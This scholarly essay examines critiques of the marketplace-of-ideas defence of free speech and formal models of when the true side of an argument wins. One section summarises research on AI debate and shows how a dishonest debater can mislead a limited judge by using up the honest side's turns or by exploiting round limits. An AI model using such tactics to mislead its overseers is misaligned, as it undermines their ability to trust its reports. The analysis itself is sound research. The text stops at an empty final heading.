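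## Critics of the marketplace of ideas since the 1960s

American judges of every outlook still appeal to the marketplace of ideas, but many scholars writing about it since the 1960s have attacked it. Blocher quotes the law professor Edwin Baker, who wrote in 1978 that almost everybody now rejected the theory's assumptions. According to the theory, truth wins because competition rewards it, each side can reach the public, and listeners judge what they hear on its merits. Critics have denied each of these premises.

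### Whether competition rewards truth

In *Speech, Truth, and the Free Market for Ideas*, Goldman and Cox argue that people who expect a free market in speech to produce truth misunderstand what markets maximise. A perfectly competitive market gives buyers as much as possible of what they will pay for, so it supplies truth only as far as buyers want it, and they may want something else more.

Suppose a town's schools are slightly worse than the county average, and 1,000 people there buy a newspaper. Each would pay up to £1 for accurate news about the schools and up to £1.30 for news that they are excellent. An accurate paper costs 80p a copy, because a reporter has to go through the exam results, and a flattering one costs 60p. If competition keeps prices down to cost, readers gain 20p from the accurate paper and 70p from the flattering one, so they all buy the flattering one. New competitors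 would only find cheaper ways to produce it. If 100 of the readers are parents choosing a school and would pay £3 for the accurate paper, somebody will print it for them. The market will then have given all the readers what they wanted to buy, but the other 900 will still believe that the schools are excellent.

These readers enjoy the flattering paper because they believe it, and they believe it because they can't easily check it. Goldman and Cox point out that people who buy information don't know what it will say until they have paid, and may still be unable to tell whether it is true after reading it. They cite the economist George Akerlof, who showed in 1970 how this kind of ignorance can ruin a market in used cars. The same thing can happen to news. Suppose a careful report costs £2 to produce and is worth £3 to a reader, while a careless one costs 20p and is worth nothing. If half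 of all reports are careful and readers can't tell which, they will pay at most £1.50 for a report. Careful reporters then lose at least 50p on each one and give up, even though readers would have paid enough to cover their costs if they could have recognised careful work.

True information also benefits people who never pay for it. An investigation that exposes a corrupt mayor might cost a paper £20,000 and save each of 10,000 residents £5. It is worth doing, but if only 2,000 of them pay 50p extra for the story, the paper loses £19,000. The law professor Daniel Farber, whom Goldman and Cox also cite, used this to argue that a constitution has to protect free speech. The residents who benefit from the story won't organise to defend the paper either, so politicians have too little reason to leave it alone.

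The best reply to Goldman and Cox is that buyers can check some things later. A newspaper that gets the football scores wrong will lose readers within a week, and investors who act on false news lose money. In some markets sellers volunteer unflattering facts, because buyers assume the worst of anyone who keeps quiet. But Goldman and Cox note that this happens only when buyers can verify what the seller discloses and someone can punish lying. So a market favours truth when mistakes are easy to detect and harm the people who make them. Politics is different because one vote hardly ever decides an election, so a voter's mistake about a tariff has almost no effect on that voter.

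Joo (2014), in *The Worst Test of Truth*, adds that the law doesn't rely on ordinary markets to find the truth. Mail fraud and securities laws control information more tightly in markets than elsewhere, on the assumption that markets are especially bad at finding the truth. Antitrust law and the ban on insider trading also take away some competitors' advantages. Yet in *Citizens United* (2010) the Supreme Court used the market comparison to strike down limits on corporate political spending, reasoning that the law should not try to equalise speakers. The economist Ronald Coase had made a similar comparison in 1974, asking why people who think the government fit to regulate goods think it unfit to regulate ideas. Anyone who relies on the metaphor has to answer both Joo and Coase, and can't do so by saying that markets are free, because markets are regulated.

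These arguments remove the economic reason for expecting truth to win, but they don't show that it loses when Ward and Pell argue in front of Orr, who has to listen to both men and can't pay to hear only the story he likes. In *Post-Truth Politics and the Competition of Ideas*, Moore (2023) complains that talk of a marketplace obscures the different ways ideas can compete. The tendency claim could hold for hearings even if it doesn't hold for newspapers.

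### Falsehoods that survive refutation

Schauer begins *Facts and the First Amendment* with falsehoods that many people believed in 2009: that Barack Obama was born in Kenya, that George W. Bush knew about the September 11 attacks in advance, that white doctors created AIDS, and that the Holocaust never happened. Anyone could look up the truth, and people kept repeating it, but belief in such falsehoods seemed to grow. Companies were also selling soap that supposedly washed off fat and earrings that supposedly made the wearer thin. Schauer calls this an embarrassment to the free-speech tradition. He suspects that the belief that more speech cures false speech may itself be a falsehood that has survived despite so much evidence against it.

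Schauer's examples refute the view that truth wins quickly whenever people are free to state it. They are weaker evidence against the claim that truth tends to prevail, because he chose falsehoods that had survived, and nobody keeps a record of the false rumours that died within a day. A fair count would need a sample of disputes chosen before their outcomes were known.

Defenders can also say that truth will win in the long run. Ingber (1984) thinks in *The Marketplace of Ideas* that this dispute can never end, because critics point to short-run defeats such as the rise of Nazism, and nobody has defined how long the long run is. He also observes that defamation law rests on the opposite of Milton's view, since people would not need to sue for libel if truth always beat falsehood.

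Schauer has a stronger argument that doesn't depend on famous cases. Free discussion may spread errors as well as truths, and earlier writers mostly counted only the truths. Suppose experts dismiss 100 opinions, of which 2 are true. If people may argue for all of them, each true opinion gains 500 believers and each false one gains only 50. In total, 1,000 people have gained a truth, but 4,900 have gained an error. Banning all 100 opinions would prevent the errors but lose both truths. Whether open argument is better than the ban depends on how much each truth and each error matters, so even the comparative claim is in doubt here. A censor who silenced only the 98 false opinions would clearly do better, but would have to know which ones were false.

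### Who gets to be heard

Both litigants could speak in an Athenian court, but newspapers and broadcasters choose whose views to carry. In *Access to the Press*, Barron (1967) argued that the marketplace theory may have suited the eighteenth century, when people argued through pamphlets, but had since become romantic. A newspaper with a local monopoly could keep an opinion from the public as effectively as a censor. According to Heins and Freedman's *Reclaiming the First Amendment*, he proposed a constitutional right of public access to both the press and broadcasting.

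Forty years later, in *Access Reconsidered*, Barron described how some owners had used their power. William Randolph Hearst approved almost everything on the front and editorial pages of his national newspaper chain. Joseph Pulitzer wanted his New York *World* to be more powerful than the president. In 1967 Barron had thought the new media conglomerates had the opposite fault, indifference to ideas. He later decided he had overstated this, because talk radio and cable news were full of commentators inciting people who already agreed with them.

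Baker and Ingber broadened the objection. Ingber takes from Baker a list of ways the market in ideas fails, including the cost of modern communication, monopoly control of the media and the exclusion of poor or unpopular groups. He says the older theory developed among pamphleteers and town meetings, where anyone who wanted to could reach the public. In his view, the modern market only adjusts differences among elites. It also defuses pressure for change, because people who think they have freely chosen their opinions are more willing to accept the system they live under.

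This objection can succeed even if truth is persuasive. Suppose Ward is right, and 70 of 100 villagers would believe him if they heard both him and Pell, but only 20 would if they heard only Pell. Pell owns the only newspaper, and Ward has time to visit 30 villagers. Of those 30, 21 will believe him, as will 14 of the other 70, for a total of 35. Most villagers therefore fail to believe the truth, although nobody has been foolish and most of those who heard both sides believe it. If the council banned Ward from speaking, only 20 would believe him, so open argument still does better than this form of censorship. But if the council made Pell print Ward's reply, 70 would believe him. Unequal access can therefore defeat the tendency claim. It also defeats the comparative claim if the alternatives to open argument include an effective right of reply.

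Such reforms are hard to put into practice. In Barron's account, few people used the right of reply that the Supreme Court upheld in *Red Lion*, and those who did usually lost. The right covered only broadcasts about controversial issues of public importance, and the regulators usually found that the broadcast did not qualify. In 1987 the same regulators abolished the broader duty to cover both sides. They gave the marketplace of ideas as their main reason, but admitted that the Supreme Court had understood that idea differently. Barron blames an agency that had become an ally of the industry. Ingber agrees with Barron about the problem but rejects others' proposed reforms as unworkable and dangerous. Barron's experience gives that view some support.

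Another reply applies no matter who enforces the rule. Magarian, who defends Barron, describes a libertarian view that the First Amendment protects whatever distribution of opportunities to speak the market produces. That may be a good account of people's rights, but anyone who relies on it gives up the claim that the resulting argument favours truth.

The internet has made publishing much easier, and Barron thought it had reduced many of the old distortions without removing the problem. People can read only so much. If all 100 villagers put up notices and each person reads five, Ward's notice will reach about five people, unless somebody decides to put it at the front.

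### Whether listeners can still judge

Herbert Marcuse, a German philosopher who had fled the Nazis, thought equal access would not be enough. In *Repressive Tolerance*, Marcuse (1965) agrees with Mill that there is an objective truth to find and that people should tolerate dissent for the sake of finding it. He also takes from Mill the condition that the people judging must be able to think for themselves. But he argues that in rich democracies a few powerful interests control the media and shape the words in which people think. If the public has learned that preparing for war is a way of working for peace, an opponent of the arms race will seem to be arguing against peace.

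Marcuse argues that hearing both sides can help the side people already believe. His example is a magazine that prints a favourable report on the FBI and a critical one. The editors have been fair, but the favourable report will probably win because readers already have a good opinion of the FBI. He also objects to a newsreader reporting the murder of civil rights workers in the same neutral tone as the weather, because he thinks calm reporting of an outrage misleads people about what has happened.

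Marcuse needs to show more than that people start with a bias, because repeated hearings can overcome one. Suppose villagers start out thinking there is only a 10 per cent chance that Ward is right, or odds of 9 to 1 against him. If each hearing multiplies the odds in his favour by 1.5, the chance rises to about 14 per cent after one hearing, so Ward still loses, but to about 56 per cent after six. Marcuse has to claim that listeners reinterpret each new argument to fit what they already think, so that Ward still loses after six hearings. He asserts this, but his examples mostly show only the initial bias.

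If Marcuse is right, open argument cannot correct the public's errors, and the comparative claim is also false. He accepts this conclusion. He wants people to hear information slanted the other way. He also wants to end tolerance of speech and assembly by groups that promote aggression, armament or racial and religious discrimination, or that oppose the extension of social security and medical care. He sums this up as intolerance towards movements of the right and tolerance towards movements of the left. He makes exceptions for science, academic discussion and private religion, and he thinks censoring art is always wrong.

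Marcuse's most powerful argument concerns the Nazis. If democrats had withdrawn tolerance when the future Nazi leaders began their campaign, he says, humanity would have had a chance of avoiding Auschwitz and a world war. Several German states did ban Hitler from speaking in public in the mid-1920s. Those bans ended before his party won mass support, so they are poor evidence of what a lasting ban would have done, but they show that the remedy is harder to apply than Marcuse suggests. Marcuse also wanted a ban to cover much more than Nazis, including people who opposed the extension of public medical care, many of whom in 1965 were no danger to anyone else's freedom to argue.

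Marcuse argues that anyone who has learned to think rationally and independently is qualified to decide which movements are regressive. He admits that in an indoctrinated society very few people would qualify, and that they would probably not be the elected officials. He defends himself partly by saying that a small elite of politicians, generals and businessmen already governs, and that intellectuals might do no worse. In a 1968 postscript, he concedes that his proposal presupposes the free society it is meant to create.

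In *On Marcuse* (1969), published in The New York Review of Books, the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre thought this was the most dangerous of Marcuse's doctrines. The purpose of tolerance, he said, is rationality, not truth. Rationality requires people to state what evidence would count against their beliefs and to let others criticise them. A rational person can correct false beliefs, whereas someone who believes the truth irrationally is likely to pick up errors later. A minority that silences its critics therefore damages its own ability to think. His evidence was the Soviet Union, where the state protected Marxism from criticism and, in his view, turned it into an irrational dogma.

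MacIntyre's reply works even if Marcuse is right about the public. Marcuse's small group of independent thinkers would need critics as much as anyone else, but under his proposal they would choose which critics to allow. Marcuse also gives outsiders no test for telling people who have escaped indoctrination from people who only think they have. The comparative claim therefore holds against his remedy, although this doesn't show that the public judges well.

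### Speech that silences, and speech that fails to count

In the late 1980s, American law professors began to argue that racist speech keeps its targets out of debate. Charles Lawrence, in *If He Hollers Let Him Go* (1990), compared a racial insult to a slap in the face, because it offers no idea that the victim could answer and tends to end the conversation. He also argued that racism leads listeners to give less weight to what black speakers say, however good it is. Mari Matsuda, in *Public Response to Racist Speech* (1989), described victims who left jobs, moved house and avoided public places. She wanted the law to punish only persecutory and hateful messages of racial inferiority aimed at a historically oppressed group. Blocher cites Richard Delgado's similar argument that racist speech distorts discussion by depriving minorities of the power to reply.

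Brandeis's remedy for bad speech was more speech, and these writers say that it fails when the bad speech prevents the reply. Douglass faced a version of this problem when his opponents questioned whether he was fit to take part in the argument. The objection is strongest for a threat or an insult to someone's face, and weaker for a pamphlet arguing that races differ in ability, because other people can answer the pamphlet in print.

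Nadine Strossen, then a leading figure in the American Civil Liberties Union, replied that officials would turn such rules against the people they were supposed to protect. The University of Michigan had a code against racist speech for about a year before a federal court struck it down in 1989. According to Strossen, white people had used it to accuse black people of racist speech in more than twenty cases. This is a serious objection to the remedy, but it doesn't dispute the harm Lawrence and Matsuda described. Their evidence counts against the tendency claim wherever one side can frighten the other into silence, or wherever listeners discount a speaker because of race.

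In *Speech Acts and Unspeakable Acts* (1993), the philosopher Rae Langton describes how people can be silenced even when they speak. She begins from J. L. Austin's observation that people do things by speaking, such as promising, warning or refusing. To succeed, they often need listeners to recognise what they are doing. If an actor on stage sees a real fire and shouts a warning, the audience may hear the words but take them for part of the play, so the actor has failed to warn them. Langton argues that pornography may silence women in a similar way, by teaching some men not to recognise "no" as a refusal of sex.

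A village can be open in the ordinary sense and still silence people in this way. Suppose Ward rents his house, and by custom only owners can object to a boundary. He stands up and says he objects. Nobody stops him, but the clerk writes nothing down, because the village doesn't count his words as an objection. A bystander counting the speakers would think both sides had been heard.

Critics of Langton question whether pornography has this effect, an empirical question that philosophy can't settle. They also note that people can explain a misunderstood refusal, as they can explain Ward's objection to the clerk. But this works only if listeners recognise the explanation as an explanation. Langton's argument shows that open debate needs more than the absence of a censor, and that we can't assume both sides have been heard just because both have spoken. It does not show that censorship would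 do better.

### The better argument under better conditions

Habermas can agree with most of these critics and still defend open argument. In *The Structural Transformation of the Public Sphere* (1962), he described how people in eighteenth-century coffee houses and journals began to judge public affairs by argument. He thought commercial media and public relations had since turned much of the public back into an audience. He later wrote that the "unforced force of the better argument" should decide any discussion that follows his rules for free and uncoerced participation.

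Habermas's rules are useful because an observer can often check whether people are following them before knowing who has won. The monopoly newspaper that Barron describes breaks the rule that everyone may take part, and the insult that Lawrence describes breaks the rule against coercion. Habermas can therefore treat the critics' evidence as showing what needs fixing in how people argue, rather than as a reason to give up on argument.

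But his theory makes no prediction about the arguments people actually have. He knows that no real discussion fully satisfies the rules, although he thinks people who argue seriously have to assume that they are satisfying them well enough. The claim that the better argument would win in an ideal discussion also shares a problem with Godwin's theory. If "better" means whatever would persuade people under ideal conditions, the claim is true by definition. If it means better supported by the evidence, the claim could be false, because charm and repetition could sway even people who are equal, free and polite.

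### Distrust of government

Other defenders gave up the claim that truth must prevail. In *Free Speech* (1982), Schauer thought falsehood had won too often to support it. He thought the better reason to prefer open argument was that governments had so often failed to identify the truth. Justice John Marshall Harlan had made the same point in 1967, citing the trial of John Scopes, whom a Tennessee jury convicted in 1925 of teaching evolution. Ingber quotes Harlan's remark that a nation with that trial in its past should hesitate to punish ideas that a jury finds false.

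This reasoning explains a difference in American law that the marketplace theory doesn't. According to Schauer, a company can face penalties for an honest but false claim about a diet product, but even a grossly careless falsehood about an election candidate seems to have constitutional protection. If truth beats falsehood in open competition, neither rule is necessary. Schauer thinks the difference makes sense because a party in power could use a law against false campaign speech to punish its challengers.

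Suppose the public judges correctly 60 times in 100 on any subject, while officials judge correctly 90 times in 100 when they have nothing to gain and 40 times in 100 when their own jobs are at stake. People would then do better to trust officials about diet soap and the public about elections. The comparative claim, that the public judges better than officials, would be false for diet soap but true for elections, even if the public is not especially good at finding the truth.

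The philosopher Larry Alexander, whom Schauer cites, questioned whether distrust of government is a special reason to protect speech, since governments also make self-interested decisions about taxes, roads and wars. The best answer is that people use speech to discover and correct abuses in those other areas. A newspaper can expose officials who build a road to benefit their friends, but a ban on newspapers criticising roads helps to hide why officials imposed it.

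Baker instead defended free speech on the ground that a community can expect people to obey its laws only if it respects them as equal and autonomous, which includes letting them speak. On this view, people keep their right to speak even if argument leads them away from the truth. Blocher objects that such theories can't leave truth out entirely, because lies interfere with the autonomy of the people they deceive, and democracies need expert knowledge to work.

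### Knowledge in place of truth

Blocher proposes to judge free speech by whether it produces knowledge, which he defines roughly as justified true belief. A lucky guess is therefore not knowledge. If a surgeon and a palm reader both correctly predict that an operation will succeed, only a patient who trusts the surgeon's prediction has a good reason for the belief. Blocher knows that philosophers have found problems with this definition. In 1963 Edmund Gettier showed that a justified true belief may still not be knowledge, as when someone reads the right time from a clock that stopped exactly twelve hours earlier.

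Blocher treats knowledge as the goal of free speech, not a condition for protecting it, so a palm reader's speech is still protected. But making knowledge the goal gives courts a reason to pay attention to the habits and institutions that give people good grounds for belief, such as universities and professions. He thinks this suits current disputes better than the marketplace theory does. People who believe outlandish things often care a great deal about truth but disagree with their opponents about which sources to trust, so telling them that truth matters won't change their minds.

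Blocher's proposal answers some of the critics. Under the marketplace theory, it is a success if the public accepts a true statement because the speaker is attractive or repeats it often, but Blocher doesn't count it as one. His proposal makes the empirical question harder, though, because we would have to find out why people believe something as well as whether it is true. Any influence that critics blame for false beliefs can also make people believe truths for bad reasons. And if courts defer to a profession about what counts as a good reason, they will also defer to it when it is wrong, as American psychiatrists were about homosexuality in 1952.

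One way to tell whether a belief is well grounded is to ask whether the person would still hold it if the facts were different. If Orr sides with Ward because he has seen the boundary stone under the hedge, he would have sided with Pell had the stone been under the ditch. But if he sides with Ward because Ward is charming, he would have done so wherever the stone was. Truth has a greater advantage in a village where more beliefs depend on the facts.

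## Mathematical models of when the true side wins

James Mill thought it morally certain that most people would judge rightly once both sides had presented their evidence with equal skill. Decades earlier, in 1785, the Marquis de Condorcet had worked out how likely a majority is to be right. According to the Mathematical Association of America, he wanted to apply probability theory to collective decisions. Economists and computer scientists have since modelled the argument that comes before the decision, including what each side can prove, what it would rather hide, and how much the judge has time to hear.

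### Majorities magnify small differences

Condorcet assumed that judges choose between two answers by majority vote, that each judge is more likely than not to be right, and that one judge's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* calls the last two assumptions competence and independence.

1000-Word Philosophy's *Marquis de Condorcet's Jury Theorem and Democracy* (2022) considers three jurors who are each right 60 per cent of the time. The chance that two particular jurors are right and the other is wrong is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4, or 14.4 per cent, and this can happen in three ways. All three are right 21.6 per cent of the time. The majority is therefore right 64.8 per cent of the time. With 25 jurors, it is right 84.6 per cent of the time.

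A smaller advantage has the same effect if there are more judges. With 101 judges who are each right 55 per cent of the time, the majority is right about 84 per cent of the time. If each is right only 51 per cent of the time, it takes about 13,500 judges to make the majority right 99 per cent of the time. So if each listener is even slightly more likely to accept a true statement than to reject it, the majority of a large public should nearly always accept it.

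But if each judge has a 45 per cent chance of being right, the majority of 101 judges is right only about 16 per cent of the time, and at 49 per cent each, the majority of 13,500 is right about 1 per cent of the time. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace wrote in *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* that when the truth runs against established prejudice, the majority will probably be wrong, and that a bigger assembly makes this more likely. Milton thought that prejudice made new truths look worse than many errors, and if he was right, adding readers would have made a new truth less likely to win a vote. Condorcet's theorem therefore can't establish the tendency claim, because it assumes that each judge tends to be right.

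Counting votes also wastes knowledge. Suppose that 100 villagers guess at random and one more knows the answer, which is close to John Stuart Mill's view of the public. The majority will be right only about 54 per cent of the time. The villager who knows would help far more by explaining the answer than by voting.

Explaining it, however, may make the judges less independent. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2010) say that real voters "notoriously" violate the independence premise, and they prove a different theorem, in which large groups can be wrong but still do better than small ones. Suppose that in 80 disputes out of 100 the available evidence points the right way, and each judge is right 60 per cent of the time. In the other 20 the evidence is misleading, and each judge is right 35 per cent of the time. The average judge is still right 55 per cent of the time, but a majority of 101 judges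 is now right about 78 per cent of the time, and no group, however large, can do better than 80 per cent. To exceed that limit, someone has to find better evidence or teach people to recognise misleading evidence.

In *Jury Theorems*, Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016) argue that competence and independence are in tension. Suppose a public meeting raises each of 101 villagers' chance of being right from 55 per cent to 65. If they improved by weighing new evidence separately, the majority would be right about 99.9 per cent of the time. If they all adopted one good speaker's opinion, the majority would be right 65 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent if they had voted without the meeting.

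### How silence gives the truth away

Condorcet's model leaves open how the judges learned what they know. Economists began to study what a judge can learn from people who know the truth but would rather not tell it.

Suppose Pell is selling Orr a horse. A vet has scored it from 1 to 10, with each score equally likely, and Pell has the certificate. He can hide the certificate but can't forge one, and Orr knows Pell has it. The better Orr thinks the horse is, the more he will pay.

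If Orr assumed that a hidden score was the average, 5.5, Pell would show him any score of 6 or more. Orr should then realise that a hidden score is between 1 and 5, which averages 3. But then Pell would do better to show a 4 or a 5, so a hidden score must be 3 or less, which averages 2. Pell would then show a 3. That leaves 1 and 2, which average 1.5, so he would also show a 2. Only a 1 is left, so Orr would know that a hidden score is a 1. Economists call this *unravelling*.

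In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) proved a general version for a salesman who may withhold facts but not misstate them. Because Pell can always show the certificate, he never has to accept less than the horse is worth, so Orr never underestimates its value. If Orr sometimes overestimated it, his estimates would be too high on average, and a buyer who understood what Pell was doing would lower them. Orr's estimate must therefore be right every time. Milgrom calls the buyer's attitude "extreme skepticism" because the buyer assumes that whatever the salesman withholds is as bad as it could be.

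In this example, the truth comes out even though only one side speaks and that side would like to hide it. Milton and Mill, by contrast, thought truth needed an encounter with its opposite. *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1985) concludes that competition between the parties may be unnecessary if the judge is strategically sophisticated, knows what facts there are to disclose and knows what the parties want. A naive Orr, who took silence to mean that the horse was average, would pay for a horse of quality 5.5 and might get one of quality 1.

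An opponent protects the naive buyer. Suppose Ward is selling a rival horse and has a copy of Pell's certificate. Orr first guesses that Pell's horse scores 5.5. If the score is 6 or more, Pell shows him the certificate, and if it is 5 or less, Ward does. Orr learns the exact score without having to suspect anyone, because a wrong guess costs one of the sellers money, and that seller can prove it wrong. Milgrom and Roberts found that competition between sufficiently opposed parties can make up for a judge's lack of sophistication and prior knowledge. Gentzkow and Kamenica state the condition behind this result: whatever the truth is, someone who can prove it wants it known. They connect the result with the long tradition of defending free speech and adversarial trials on the ground that competition brings out information.

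This is the best theoretical argument for hearing both sides, and it explains what an opponent adds. But opponents may share an interest in hiding a fact. If both horses came from a stable with an infectious disease, neither Ward nor Pell would mention it. Two political parties that took money from the same swindler would have the same reason to keep quiet, and an open debate between them would not reveal the payments.

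The result also depends on what people can prove. Suppose that half of all sellers have lost their certificates and Orr can't tell which ones. He can no longer assume that a seller who shows no certificate is hiding a bad score. If he reasons correctly, he will value a horse with no certificate at about 4.6, so sellers who still have certificates with scores of 1 to 4 will pretend to have lost them. Milgrom mentions this difficulty but leaves it for others to explore. A rival with a copy of the certificate would solve the problem, unless he had lost his copy too.

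Lying causes more trouble. Vaccari (2023) notes that a judge can rely on well-informed opponents when misreporting is prohibitively expensive, but that people can often misreport at a reasonable cost. If forging a certificate costs Pell £50 and raises the price by £400, Orr learns little from seeing one. Ward could produce a different certificate, and Orr would have to decide which to believe, as a juror does with conflicting witnesses.

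In all these cases, at least one party already knows the truth. If no vet has examined the horse, there are no findings to disclose. The models describe how known truths reach a judge, and they give no reason to think that argument discovers new ones.

### When the judge can't hear everything

A sceptical buyer with unlimited time can demand every document. Milgrom also considers a buyer who can take in only some of the facts, and finds that the salesman will report the most favourable ones. If ten vets have scored the horse and Orr has time to read only three reports, Pell might show him a 9 and two 8s. Orr can infer that the other seven scores are 8 or lower, but he can't tell how low they are.

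In *Debates and Decisions*, Glazer and Rubinstein (2001) looked for the rules that would help such a judge most. Suppose Ward says that schooling has improved in most of five capitals (Bangkok, Manila, Brussels, Cairo and Mexico City), and Pell says that it has got worse in most of them. Both know what happened in each city. All five cities count equally, neither man can misreport a city, and each may mention only cities that support him. Orr, the judge, has time to hear about only two. There are 32 possible combinations of better and worse, and the best rule gives the wrong verdict in the fewest of them.

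If Orr hears only Ward and asks for any two cities that improved, Ward wins wrongly in the ten combinations where exactly two did. Orr does better if he requires both cities to come from the same group, either the two in the Far East or the three elsewhere. When three or more cities have improved, at least two must be in the same group, so Ward never loses when he is right. He wins wrongly in only four combinations.

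| What Orr does | Wrong verdicts out of 32 |
|---|---|
| Hears Ward name any two cities | 10 |
| Hears Ward name two cities from one group | 4 |
| Hears one city from each man at the same time, under the best rule | 5 |
| Hears Ward, then Pell's reply, under the best rule | 3 |
| Hears Ward, then requires a reply from the same group | 7 |
| Hears Ward claim three cities, and lets Pell disprove one | 0 |

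The best rule for an argument and a reply specifies which cities Pell may answer with for each city Ward might name. If Pell answers with any other city, Orr treats this as an admission that Pell had no proper answer. For some pairs of cities, neither is a good answer to the other under this rule, so Ward wins by naming either one if Pell replies with the other. Every city is equally good evidence, but how much it helps depends on which city it answers.

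People already seem to reason a little like this. Glazer and Rubinstein asked 38 students in Tel Aviv which city would best answer bad news from Bangkok. Half chose Manila, and no other city got more than 21 per cent. When the bad news came from Amsterdam, 78 per cent of another 62 students chose Brussels. Geography has nothing to do with how many cities improved, but if Pell answers Bangkok with Cairo, listeners may suspect that Manila would have hurt his case. On this view, a habit that looks like a fallacy may be a sensible way to get more information from a short debate.

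The best rule is too complicated for everyday use because it needs a separate list of replies for each city. Orr reaches seven wrong verdicts with the simple rule that a reply must come from the same group, compared with four when Orr uses the same groups and hears only Ward. So hearing one side can be better than hearing both when the rules are simple and there is very little time. This is a problem for the view that open argument helps truth merely by letting each side speak.

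The row with no wrong verdicts uses a different procedure. Ward names three cities that he says have improved, and Pell wins only if he can show that one of them has not. If Ward is right, he can name three that Pell can't refute. If he is wrong, at most two have improved, so any three he names must include one that has not. Pell knows which of Ward's claims to attack, so Orr has to check only one fact. This is the most encouraging result in Glazer and Rubinstein's paper for defenders of open argument, but they mention the procedure and set it aside because they wanted to study arguments and counterarguments.

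### One fact too many

Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, modelled longer exchanges. Other researchers have studied how hard a problem AI debate could help a judge with little computing power to settle. In Kovařík and Carey's model, each debater gives an answer, then the two take turns revealing facts, with the same number of turns each. The judge combines the facts correctly but ignores that the debaters chose which ones to reveal. Each debater's reward depends on giving an answer closer to the judge's final belief than the opponent's answer is. Debaters gain nothing by lying, because the judge can check a fact.

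The true answer wins if the debate has at least as many rounds as there are facts that the answer depends on. Either debater can then reveal every relevant fact without the other's help, so neither can gain by giving a false answer.

Truth can lose completely when the answer depends on one more fact than there are rounds. Suppose a bridge is safe only if all four of its cables are sound, and all four are. The judge expects only one cable in a hundred to be sound, and the debate has three rounds. The honest side can show the judge three sound cables, while the opponent talks about something irrelevant, such as the paint. The judge still thinks there is a 99 per cent chance that the fourth cable is bad and concludes that the bridge is unsafe, even though nobody has lied and the judge has calculated the probabilities correctly.

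On other questions, the judge does badly on average, not just in unlucky cases. Suppose a lamp has four switches, and flipping any one of them turns the lamp on if it was off, or off if it was on. Someone who knows the positions of only three switches has no information about whether the lamp is on. In a three-round debate, either debater can keep the judge at 50 per cent by never mentioning a switch. Because debaters do best by matching what the judge will end up believing, both will say "50 per cent", even though both can see whether the lamp is on.

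The dishonest side can also use up the honest side's turns by raising unlikely problems. The honest side has to spend a turn on each one, showing that an equally unlikely remedy is in place. If there are five rounds and the honest side needs three turns to make its case, answering three such problems leaves it only two. Kovařík and Carey add that some problems take several turns to answer. Rousseau's complaint that falsehood can take endless forms matters most in a debate with a time limit.

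Truth does better when each fact is separate evidence, as with the pros and cons of a car. Each side presents its strongest evidence, and the error depends on the evidence they had no time to present. Suppose Orr starts undecided. Ward has ten facts that each double the odds in his favour, and Pell has two that each multiply the odds against Ward by eight. All the evidence together favours Ward by 16 to 1 (1,024 to 64). If each man may present only two facts, the evidence Orr hears favours Pell by 16 to 1 (64 to 4). The odds are even after six rounds, and Ward leads only from the seventh. A short debate therefore favours a side with a few strong facts over one with many weaker ones.

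Kovařík and Carey also suggest a warning sign that people can look for without knowing the truth, which is that the judge's belief depends on who speaks last. In their model, speaking last never hurts a debater and may help. Suppose the judge ends up 30 per cent sure of a claim when one side speaks last and 80 per cent sure when the other does. Those beliefs are 50 points apart, so at least one must be 25 points or more from the right answer. But a judge who is equally wrong in either order would show no gap, as in the bridge example, where the judge reaches the same wrong answer whoever speaks last.

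### Choosing the rule that names the winner

In *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate*, Heckett and Conitzer (2025) ask how much a judge can gain by choosing the rule well. In their example, a politician wants to know whether past rises in the minimum wage mostly went with higher or lower productivity. Of the 40 cases, 32 point one way and 8 the other. Two economists on opposite sides know all the cases, and the politician has time to check four from each economist. Both can easily supply four, so the politician learns nothing when they do.

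But one economist can choose among 35,960 sets of four cases, and the other among only 70. The politician can exploit this by announcing a preference unrelated to wages, such as for countries with seven-letter names, because the economist with more cases is more likely to be able to satisfy it.

One version of this idea ranks all possible submissions at random in advance and lets the higher-ranked one win. The economist with only 8 cases then wins about 0.2 per cent of the time (70 ÷ 36,030). If the politician had asked for one case from each, that economist would have won 20 per cent of the time (8 ÷ 40). A more elaborate rule picks the right economist more than 99.99 per cent of the time, but it requires each economist to know which cases the other could use. If they don't know this, then as one side's options increasingly outnumber the other's, the error can't in general fall nearly as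 fast.

These rules are impressive but hard to use. The politician has to commit to the rule beforehand, and the elaborate one involves a table with about 65 million rows and as many columns. Heckett and Conitzer also prove that deciding whether a perfect rule exists is NP-complete, so a fast general method for deciding this would also quickly solve a large family of problems for which no fast method is known.

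A more basic problem is that the rule picks the economist with more examples, who may be wrong about what the politician should do. If booms raised productivity in those 32 cases and also led governments to raise minimum wages, the examples would be true, but higher minimum wages might still not cause growth. The rule would then pick the misleading side almost every time, just as a slight prejudice among voters almost always decides the vote when there are many of them.

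### Why disputes about justice fit badly

In each of these models, the truth has an advantage that the judge can use. Condorcet's judges are each more likely to be right than wrong, Ward can show a low score that Pell would like to hide, and an economist with more cases can meet more unusual demands. The mathematicians assume this advantage and then work out how much of it a procedure preserves. They also assume that the judge wants the truth, unlike many of the newspaper buyers Goldman and Cox had in mind. The models are therefore most useful for predicting when open argument will fail, such as when nobody can check the claims, every informed party wants to hide the same fact, or time runs out.

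The models also assume that a right answer exists before anyone votes. Dietrich and Spiekermann call this the main metaphysical assumption of jury theorems. Someone who thinks there are truths about justice can accept it, but will still have trouble with the models' other assumptions. Suppose Orr has to weigh Ward's deed against the thirty years that Pell's family has worked the strip, and has heard everything both men know. If he gives ownership three points and labour two, Ward wins, and if he reverses the weights, Pell wins. No certificate shows which weights are correct. A vote among 101 judges would show which weights are more common in the village, but it would be evidence of the correct weights only if villagers tend to choose them, which is what the argument was supposed to show.

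Some moral arguments depend on facts that people can check, as Douglass's did when he cited Virginia's criminal laws. A debate can expose a contradiction without settling how much weight each consideration deserves, much as Pell can refute Ward's claim about three cities by disproving it for one. But a slaveholder could escape the contradiction by rejecting the laws, and Douglass would then have to start again from something else the slaveholder accepted.

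## Experiments on whether people come to believe what is true

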